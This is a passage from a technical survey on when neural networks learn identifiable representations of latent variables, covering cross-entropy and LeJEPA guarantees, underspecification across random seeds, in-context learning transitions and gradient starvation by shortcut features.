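Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe such a world for classification. The latent variables z of each example form a point on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c, and its examples scatter around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κv_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. An unknown function turns z into the observation x and never gives two values of z the same x. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

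p(c|x) = exp(κv_c·z) / Σ exp(κv_c′·z).

This is the network's own formula with z in place of f(x) and κv_c in place of g(c). So if there are enough classes and their centres are spread out enough, the final hidden state of a network that matches these probabilities is a linear function of z. The class names hardly matter, since the paper proves a similar result for training in which every example has its own label.

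In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear function of the hidden state recovered z with an R² of 0.998. R² fell to 0.821 with 20 latent variables and to 0.655 with very tight clusters, although both settings met the assumptions about the world. The theorem concerns the global minimum with unlimited data, whereas these networks learned from 1,000 samples. R² was still 0.996 when the researchers broke one of the assumptions by scattering the examples with Gaussian noise. They also trained a network only to name the category of an object in computer-generated scenes. A linear function of its hidden state predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a linear function of the raw pixels.

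Text calls for a different model, because its latent variables are often categories, such as topic or sentiment. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, show that, under their assumptions, next-token training leads to

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b,

where the list in brackets has an entry for every combination c of concept values. The hidden state is then approximately a linear function of log beliefs about the concepts, which resembles a belief state. But A usually can't be inverted. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, and hidden states have only thousands of numbers. The result therefore describes what determines the hidden state without guaranteeing that a probe can recover every concept. It also assumes that the context and the next token together almost settle which concepts are present, which is doubtful for ambiguous text.

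### A preference for simple solutions

Zhang and colleagues rely on an inductive bias instead of a particular distribution of latent variables. They treat each latent variable as a bit with the value +1 or −1, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of bits in any one product. For example, z₁ has degree 1, and z₁z₂, which is +1 when the two bits agree, has degree 2. Among all the solutions that fit its tasks, a network with a low-degree bias learns the one whose steps have the lowest total degree.

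Computing a general representation first never lowers this total for a single task, but it can for many tasks, because the network computes the representation only once.

The tasks also determine which representation lets a network predict them with the lowest average degree. Suppose a network can represent two latent bits either as z₁ and z₂ or as z₁ and z₁z₂. Both options contain all the information, since multiplying z₁ by z₁z₂ gives z₂. Predicting z₂ has degree 1 with the true bits and degree 2 with the alternative, while for predicting z₁z₂ the degrees are reversed. If every possible function is equally likely to be a task, these differences cancel, and all complete representations have the same average degree. But if functions of low degree in the true variables are even slightly more likely to be tasks, the representation with the lowest average degree encodes each true bit separately,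 up to its sign and the order of the bits.

Real tasks are plausibly mostly simple functions of the true variables, since real data are highly compressible. Other assumptions are harder to accept. The proof needs unlimited tasks, including some whose answer is a single latent variable, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that those direct tasks are often unnecessary. It also assumes that every combination of latent values occurs. If every photograph with a ruler showed a malignant lesion, this assumption would fail for ruler and malignancy, the two variables the designers want to separate.

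The result also depends on the architecture, because a function of low degree may be hard for a particular network to compute. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such networks can fit a curve like x² inside the range of their training data but become inaccurate outside it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLU units with units that compute x or x², the networks extrapolated much better.

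### LeJEPA and Gaussian worlds

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a guarantee for LeJEPA, a training method that doesn't predict tokens or labels. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames, and brings their hidden states closer together. The network could do this perfectly by giving every observation the same hidden state, so training also pushes the distribution of hidden states towards that of independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

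In the world they consider, the N latent variables are themselves independent Gaussians. Between observations, each changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old value and the new one. An unknown function turns the latent variables into an observation, which the network turns into a hidden state h(z). The loss is the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′). Because each component of the hidden state has variance 1, this equals 2N − 2ΣE[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)], so the loss is lowest when every component is as strongly correlated as possible from one observation to the next.

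A component of the hidden state that is a linear function of the latent variables has a correlation of ρ. Any other component is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, and the part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ. If the parts' shares of the variance are w₁, w₂, w₃, …, the component's correlation is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, which reaches ρ only when w₁ = 1. For ρ = 0.9, a component whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855 and adds 0.29 to the loss, compared with 0.20 for a linear one. The hidden state that minimizes the loss is therefore a linear function of the latent variables. Since its components must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, that function must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

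This guarantee holds only for Gaussian latent variables. If they had another distribution, a rotated copy of them would not be Gaussian either, so the correct representation would violate LeJEPA's own constraint. Klindt and colleagues prove that relaxing the constraint, so that components need only be uncorrelated with variance 1, doesn't remove the restriction. Training then favours the features that change most slowly. For a latent variable with density p that moves by steady random diffusion, such a feature φ satisfies, in suitable units,

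φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −λφ

for some constant λ. If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be linear in z. That makes log p a parabola and p a Gaussian. By contrast, a variable that diffuses between walls at 0 and 1 has a uniform distribution, and its slowest feature is cos(πz). Moving z from 0.45 to 0.55 changes this feature by 0.31, but moving it from 0 to 0.1 changes it by only 0.05. The representation keeps the values in order and distorts the distances between them.

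Klindt and colleagues also trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process, a linear function of the hidden state recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from an arm reaching for targets, linear functions of the angles explained at most half of the variance in the hidden states. Even at the best spacing between frames, predictions of the two angles from the hidden state had an R² of only about 0.8. The reaching data broke several assumptions, including equal rates of change for the two joints, so non-Gaussian angles may not explain the whole drop.

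If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the loss is δ above its minimum and the components are exactly uncorrelated with variance 1. Then some rotation of the true latent variables matches the hidden state with an expected squared error of at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11, which is small compared with each latent variable's variance of 1.

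Even a perfect result leaves the latent variables mixed by an unknown rotation. For example, two numbers in a robot's hidden state might each combine the positions of a cup and a knife, so changing either number would change both positions. The right rotation can't be found from the distribution of hidden states, because rotating independent Gaussians with equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the observations instead. If each latent variable affects a different set of observed variables, and the effects don't cancel, the right rotation is the one that leaves the fewest links between the components of the hidden state and the observed variables. This recovers the latent variables up to sign and order.

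### Nearly perfect predictions with unrelated representations

Getting cross-entropy close to its minimum guarantees much less about a network's hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map relates their hidden states. If every input has a single correct label, both networks can also come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

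A simple case of their construction has four classes and a hidden state of two numbers. The vectors g(y) are arrows of length r, with cat pointing east, dog north, ship west and truck south. The hidden state for each image is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its class. For an image of a ship, the logits are r for ship, 0 for dog and truck, and −r for cat. At r = 10, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999.

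Swapping ship and truck, by moving both their hidden states and their arrows, leaves the loss exactly the same. The hidden state for a ship is the negative of the hidden state for a cat in the original network, but at right angles to it in the swapped one. Any linear map would keep the two as negatives of each other, so no linear map turns the original hidden states into the swapped ones.

The networks' predictions differ only in how they rank very unlikely classes. Given a ship, the original network assigns dog a probability of 0.000045 and cat a probability of 0.000000002, and the swapped network reverses these figures. The relative entropy between their predictions is only 0.00045 nats, because relative entropy weights each difference in log probability by the probability of that class. Lengthening the arrows g(y) brings the relative entropy as close to zero as desired without changing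 the hidden states. The proof of linear identifiability fails when the predictions match only approximately, because it also requires the log odds of unlikely classes to match.

In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, relative entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the vectors increased from 3 to 18. Mean canonical correlation, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

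A similar rearrangement appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, again with a final hidden state of two numbers. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks performed equally well without making nearly the same predictions, which differed by a relative entropy of over 1 nat. The two-dimensional hidden state also makes rearrangements likely, because classes arranged in a circle have only two neighbours each. In nine dimensions, ten class centres can all be equally far apart, and swapping two of them is then a linear map. Language models have too many tokens for all of them to be equally far apart in the hidden state.

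Models with similar predictions also have similar representations if the distance between predictions gives unlikely outputs enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that rescales each output's log probabilities by how much they vary and then takes the largest discrepancy. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representations. For two dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25. The distance between the CIFAR-10 runs was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

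*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses the root mean square distance between the two networks' lists of logits. As this distance approaches zero, the mean canonical correlation must approach 1. In the compass example with r = 10, the swap produces a logit distance of 14.1, which is far from zero.

Relative entropy also limits the logit distance if no probability ever falls below some floor τ, but the limit is loose:

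squared logit distance ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × relative entropy.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000. Even at that value, a relative entropy of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23,000. This weak guarantee matters for distillation, in which developers train a small network to copy a large one's predictions. In the researchers' image experiments, small networks trained to copy the logits preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could detect in the large network than those trained to minimise relative entropy.

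### Which assumptions real training can meet

No training run reaches the exact minimum on unlimited data, so the guarantees that hold despite small errors matter most in practice. For language models trained with cross-entropy, the available guarantees allow only slight errors, because almost every token is extremely unlikely in any given context. But the theorem by Nielsen and colleagues shows only that networks with small errors but mismatched representations exist, and gradient descent may seldom find them. In their simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations, and other researchers have measured convergence between much larger networks.

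The assumptions about the world are harder to defend. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that an object's orientation doesn't fit their spherical model, because a full turn brings the object back to where it started. LeJEPA's guarantee requires latent variables to be independent, but some are correlated, such as malignancy and the presence of a ruler. We also can't tell from observations alone whether latent variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables relevant to a task often combine many small influences, which tends to produce a bell curve. That may be true of some natural quantities, but their own example of a reaching arm shows that purposeful behaviour can produce data that doesn't follow a bell curve.

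Natural photographs offer only an indirect test, because nobody knows their true latent variables. Klindt and colleagues instead used nine properties that human annotators had marked in ImageNet photographs. Linear probes on a LeJEPA network identified these properties with an average accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 55.5% from raw pixels and 50% from guessing. The network had learned something about the properties, but the result is far from the almost perfect recovery in simulated Gaussian worlds.

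## What a finite sample leaves undetermined

The guarantees in the previous section assume unlimited data. A real training set is finite, so some features will predict the answers in it by chance, and many rules will fit it equally well.

### Correlations that arise by chance

Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of skin lesions, 50 malignant and 50 benign. A stray hair has nothing to do with cancer and appears in each photograph with probability one half. The hair "matches" the label when it is present on a malignant lesion or absent from a benign one, which happens with probability one half for each photograph. The probability of at least 65 matches is therefore

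Σ C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018,

where k runs from 65 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of 100. One irrelevant feature will seldom do this well, but among 10,000 independent ones about 18 will. About 18 more will match 35 times or fewer, and a network can use those just as easily by treating the feature's absence as the warning sign.

Chance correlations become more misleading in combination. A majority vote of 17 features that each match 65 labels would classify about 90% of the training photographs correctly, because the features mostly fail on different photographs, but it would be right only half the time on new patients. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates the same problem with numerical variables. The largest correlation between one variable and a set of unrelated ones rises with the size of the set, and researchers can also search for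 combinations of the unrelated variables. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how large the best such correlation will be when the variables and the outcome are independent, a baseline that a real discovery should beat.

More data quickly removes these chance matches. With n examples, the best of m irrelevant features matches, on average, at most a fraction 1/2 + √(ln m/(2n)) of the labels. For 10,000 features, the excess over one half is at most 21 percentage points with 100 examples and 2 points with 10,000. Squaring the number of features, to 100 million, raises the limit on that excess by a factor of only 1.4. A test set also exposes chance matches, even if it comes from the same collection, because a match that arises by luck in one set of photographs doesn't carry over to another.

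### Correlations that more data confirms

Collecting more photographs from the same clinics doesn't solve the problem of the ruler beside a lesion, because rulers are correlated with malignancy in those photographs too. Suppose rulers appear beside 60% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones at these clinics. In a set with equal numbers of each, labeling a lesion malignant whenever there is a ruler, and benign otherwise, would be right 70% of the time. The standard error of this figure is about 5 percentage points when it is estimated from 100 photographs, and close to zero with a million. Only photographs from clinics that use rulers differently would show that the figure varies between clinics.

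*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting errors structural failures. Its example is the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A network must use the ink to reach the lowest possible loss, for the same reason it must use the ruler.

The paper's main subject is a failure that can occur even when the lowest-loss solutions include a good one. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. For example, if every malignant lesion in a dataset has a ragged outline and a bluish tint, and no benign lesion has either, then a network can rely on the outline, the tint or any mixture of the two and get the same loss and test score. The choice matters only when the network is given a lesion with one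 feature but not the other.

Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions, as a simulated epidemic shows. In a standard model, βIS/N people become infected per day, where I is the number of people currently infected, S is the number still susceptible, and N is the total population. Each person stays infectious for T days on average. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/T. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and T separately. Both β = 0.3 with T = 5 and β = 0.15 with T = 20 give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of T, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of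 magnitude.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Identically trained networks should fail in much the same way if the failure is structural, but differently if it comes from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

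Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Networks that make more mistakes can differ on more images, and on both sets the rate of disagreement was about two thirds of the average error rate. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is therefore better evidence that the seeds produced different rules.

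Seeds also affected which shortcuts language models used. D'Amour and colleagues used five pretraining runs of BERT, an early language model, to make 100 versions that scored how similar two sentences were. The versions' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Evidence from medical images was mixed. Ten retinal classifiers varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data, but sampling noise partly explained differences in how skin classifiers performed across skin types.

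*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured what this means for individual patients, using 1,500 networks trained on five kinds of medical image. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 50 copies that differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best one in their group. Yet the share of cases in which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The 50% figure is high partly because a case counts even if only one of the 50 copies disagrees. The test sets were also finite, so copies that are statistically indistinguishable can still differ in their true accuracy. In one group of ultrasound networks, the measured accuracies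 differed by up to 16%.

Disagreement between copies is a useful warning, and Lockfisch and colleagues propose referring such cases to a doctor. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because all the copies gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, as would happen if they had all learned the same structural correlation. Variation between seeds also makes designs harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to conclude that one medical-imaging model beats another.

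The reward models used in reinforcement learning have the same weakness. These are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them and found that their accuracy on familiar data was similar. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. A language model trained against one reward model becomes tuned to the particular way that one scores answers, and the reward models' scores for its answers diverge more as training continues.

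How much language models trained with different random seeds differ in their next-token predictions depends on the models' size and the kind of word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the relative entropy between the predictions of such models, which had 14 million to 410 million weights. At the start of training, every model gave all tokens nearly the same probability, so their predictions were similar but inaccurate. The predictions became more alike as the models learned how common each word was, then diverged as the models began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. The larger models later converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions differed most for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs. One would expect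 a finite sample to leave these predictions the least determined, because it contains few examples of each rare word.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which released 45 of the training runs in this family of models, found that training dynamics were highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. Seeds are more likely to produce large differences when a test requires something that the training data don't settle. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Both a general method of addition and one that works only up to 35 digits fit the training data.

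Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its final layers with random ones and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. For a model three times as large, a 10% share was enough. A larger share of relevant data, or a larger model, can therefore make the outcome depend less on chance.

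### From stored cases to a general rule

Whether a network learns a general rule depends on the variety of its data as well as the amount. Researchers have studied this most precisely through in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers sequences of inputs x and noisy outputs y = w·x + noise. Each sequence used one list w of eight coefficients, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The training sequences used only M different lists, so a model could succeed in two ways. It could store all M lists and average them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of that list's squared errors on the examples so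 far and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the researchers' value of 0.25, a list with a total error of 0.5 gets 20 times the weight of one with a total of 2. Or the model could ignore the stored lists and use ridge regression, which calculates

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

from the inputs X and outputs y it has seen. This works for any w, including new ones, but is slightly less accurate on the M training tasks.

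With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had stored them, and failed on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks pushed the transformer towards relying on stored tasks. Above the threshold, it pushed the transformer towards ridge regression, even though relying on stored tasks would have given a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while larger networks raised it.

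Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the general rule can be temporary. They studied regression and two other kinds of task. At intermediate levels of task variety, transformers first behaved as though they had learned the general rule and later switched to the stored tasks. They attribute the switch to a trade-off between loss and complexity. The general rule is simpler, so it has an early advantage, but evidence for the more accurate stored solution accumulates as training continues. With three fitted parameters, their model of this trade-off closely predicted the transformers' outputs.

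Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone. Their documents come from a set of topics, each of which is a list of probabilities for the K words in a vocabulary. A general rule for any topic, including a new one, is to predict a word with probability

(c + 1)/(t + K),

where c is the number of times it has occurred among the t words so far. If a word has occurred 3 times in 8 and the vocabulary has 32 words, its probability is 4/40, or 0.1. A specialised network instead stores the training topics and works out which one a document belongs to. For D topics, it has to learn D(K − 1) independent probabilities. After training on n words in total, an ideal learner's average loss is still about D(K − 1)/2n nats above the minimum. With 512 topics and 32 words, there are 15,872 probabilities to learn, and the excess falls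 to 0.05 nats after about 159,000 words.

The amount of data needed to learn the general rule doesn't depend on the number of topics, so with enough topics a model learns the general rule first. It specialises once the training words outnumber the probabilities to be learned. Small transformers matched both predictions. As they specialised, their loss fell on the training topics and rose on new ones. This change came sooner with more documents on the same topics and later with more topics.

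Researchers often call the specialised solution "memorising", but Cagnetta and Christensen object that the network stores the topics, not the individual documents. The specialised network is the more accurate model of the process that generated its data, because it has learned the actual topics that process used. It is less accurate only as a model of a wider world that includes other topics.

It is less clear whether specialisation always prevails in the end. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that it does as the data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of such a limit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The networks memorised the chains when there were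 fewer than about 94. With more chains, they first learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict whatever had followed. The delay before they began to memorise grew steeply with the number of chains. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, where the network can no longer store them reliably.

Near the lower threshold, the result again depended on the seed. Of 64 networks trained with 94 chains, some learned the general rule early and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. The threshold also moved when Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of learning. It roughly doubled when they slowed learning in the part of the network that implements the general rule. The data alone therefore don't determine how much variety a network needs to learn the general rule.

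The variety of training tasks depends on how much they differ as well as how many there are. Ten thousand regression problems with nearly identical coefficients would reveal little about problems with other coefficients. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured variety by something other than the number of tasks and found a similar transition, from transformers that could learn only tasks like those in training to ones that could handle any linear function. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that enough variety lets a model generalise even to regions that the training distribution never samples.

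### How much data a map of positions needs

A finite sample can also leave the geometry of a representation undetermined. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) measured this with sine waves, a simpler version of the planetary orbits that another team had used to test transformers. They divided the range of positions from −1 to 1 into V equal bins and treated each bin as a token. The network began with a random list of numbers for each bin. These numbers didn't indicate that bin 41 lay next to bin 42, so the network had to learn the order from how the waves moved between bins.

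After training transformers to predict the next bin, the researchers fitted a linear function that read each bin's position from its list of numbers. For D training tokens, the error of this learned map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

With 1,024 bins, the formula gives an error of 0.22 for 6,400 tokens and 0.009 for 102,400, the smallest and largest samples used in the fit. Doubling the data with the same bins divides the error by 2^1.15, or about 2.2. If the number of bins doubles instead, the error rises by a factor of 2^1.33, or about 2.5. To keep the map equally good, D^1.15 must grow by that factor, so the data must grow by

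2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2.

A finer description of the world therefore needs more data overall and slightly more per bin. Using fewer bins gives a better map from the same sample but limits how precisely the network can specify a position.

The formula describes the best map reached during training. With little data, the map improved at first and then deteriorated as the network overfitted. The formula also comes from a narrow range of small experiments. When Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the error at the largest sample sizes fell much more slowly than the formula suggests.

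## Which features gradient descent learns first

When several rules fit the training data, which one a network uses depends partly on which features it learned first. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simpler predictive features first and rely on them. *Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study the training process, cites evidence that networks first learn how the class averages differ, then how pairs of input variables vary together, and only later more complex statistics. Language models also learn early in training which tokens tend to follow each token.

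This order matters mainly because, once networks have learned the easier features, the loss often causes them to learn the harder ones more slowly than they otherwise would.

### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Suppose a classifier has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and outputs a single number f(x) whose sign is its answer. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the usual −log p becomes

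ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

which is known as the logistic loss. Its slope is

−dℓ/dm = 1/(1 + e^m) = sigmoid(−m).

By the chain rule, this factor multiplies the example's effect on every weight in the network. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.0067 when the margin is 5, regardless of which feature produced the margin.

Now let the output be 10·w_r·r + w_o·o, where r = ±1 indicates whether a skin photograph contains a ruler and o = ±1 indicates whether the lesion's outline is ragged. Both features match the label in every photograph, but the ruler is easier to detect, so its signal is ten times as strong. The gradient for w_r is ten times as large as the gradient for w_o, and each unit of w_r also adds ten times as much to the margin. The ruler's contribution to the margin therefore grows 100 times as fast as the outline's.

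If both weights start at zero and training takes very small steps, the margin after time t satisfies

m + e^m − 1 = Kt,

where K is 1 for the outline alone and 101 for the two features together. On its own, the outline reaches a margin of 5 at t = 152. With the ruler present, the total margin at that time is 9.6, and the outline supplies only 1/101 of it, or less than 0.1. The outline is as visible and as predictive as before, but the ruler has used up nearly all the pull. This is gradient starvation.

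A few exceptions change the outcome. Suppose the ruler gives the wrong answer in 1% of photographs, the outline is always right, and the ruler already contributes 5 to the output while the outline contributes almost nothing. The margin is 5 on most photographs and −5 on the exceptions, where the pull is 0.9933. The total pull on the outline's weight is

0.99 × 0.0067 + 0.01 × 0.9933 ≈ 0.017.

The pull on the outline is now about 30 times weaker than at the start, and 60% of it comes from the 1% of examples that are exceptions. The exceptions also push the ruler's weight down. If they make up a share λ of the data and the outline still contributes almost nothing, the ruler's contribution settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 4.6 for λ = 0.01. The pull on the outline is then 2λ(1 − λ), or about 0.02, and it stays there until the network learns the outline or fits the exceptions another way, such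 as by memorising them. Without exceptions, the pull keeps shrinking towards zero.

Exceptions also affect which feature gets ahead in the first place. At the start, every example pulls equally, so examples that contradict a feature cancel an equal number that support it. If the shortcut matches the label in a share α of the data, a net share of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 remains. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that a simplified network learns the shortcut first if

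β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs to be only 1.11 times as strong. They also trained an image classifier on Waterbirds, a collection in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. For land birds on land, the network's response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

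### Early evidence

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a class whose examples all share one feature, while only some have a second. The shared feature raises the margin on every example, which slows the learning of the rarer one.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that the bias towards simple features can be extreme. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. In one dataset, every feature was perfectly predictive, but the simplest needed only a single cut-off, while each of the others had alternating bands of positive and negative examples. The trained networks used only the simplest feature, even when there were 249 others. Shuffling the values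 of all the complex features among the examples had no effect, whereas shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks with the same architectures learned the complex ones and again reached 100% accuracy.

Starvation alone can explain that result, since a network that already predicts perfectly has little to gain from learning more features. More surprisingly, the networks still relied on the simple feature when the researchers made it only 95% accurate and left the complex ones perfect. Their accuracy was about 95% on test data but between 98% and 99.9% on training data, so they had probably memorised most of the training examples where the simple feature was wrong. That would have removed the remaining training signal for learning the complex features.

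Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, but they used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), instead of the logistic loss. Under the hinge loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin m reaches 1, so the proof doesn't directly cover the loss that most classifiers use.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained with cross-entropy loss. They defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength when the network's output is approximately a linear function of its weights. In an example with points on a plane, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight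 line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation methods didn't help, but a penalty on large outputs did. This is consistent with large margins being the cause, because the penalty stops the margins from growing and so preserves the gradient.

### A proof for a shortcut that competes with XOR

In the ruler example, both features were ready-made inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that has to construct the true feature in its hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, all +1 or −1. The label is

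y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Neither number says anything about the label by itself, so no weighted sum of the two can predict it. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, the majority group, and has the opposite sign in the rest, the minority group. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

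The network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once with the logistic loss, estimating the gradient at each step from a small, fresh batch of examples. Four hidden units are enough to compute the true rule, y = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|). To learn it, units must develop large weights on x₁ and x₂ with the right combination of signs. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the size of this signal component in each unit and compare it with the unit's weight on x₃.

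Training begins with a very short phase of about √(log d/d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. In some units, the output weight a and the weight on x₃ initially have opposite signs, so these units push the network's answer away from the shortcut. By the end of this phase, the two signs agree in every unit.

For the next (log log d)/η steps or so, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. If θ is the size of the initial weights, each step changes the two components by roughly

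shortcut: η(|w₃| + θ)
signal: at most η(|w_sig| + θ/√d),

leaving out constants and powers of log d. Both can grow by a similar factor per step, but the shortcut gets a much larger head start. Nothing is suppressing the signal yet. By the end of this phase, however, the network's answer on almost every input is simply x₃.

The remaining phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about +γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ depends on the squares of the shortcut weights. The change in a shortcut weight per step is proportional to

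ηw₃(1 − λ − sigmoid(γ)),

so it slows down as γ rises. The bound on the signal's growth shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ), apart from a small remainder. This is the fading pull from the ruler example, now in a network that has to construct its features.

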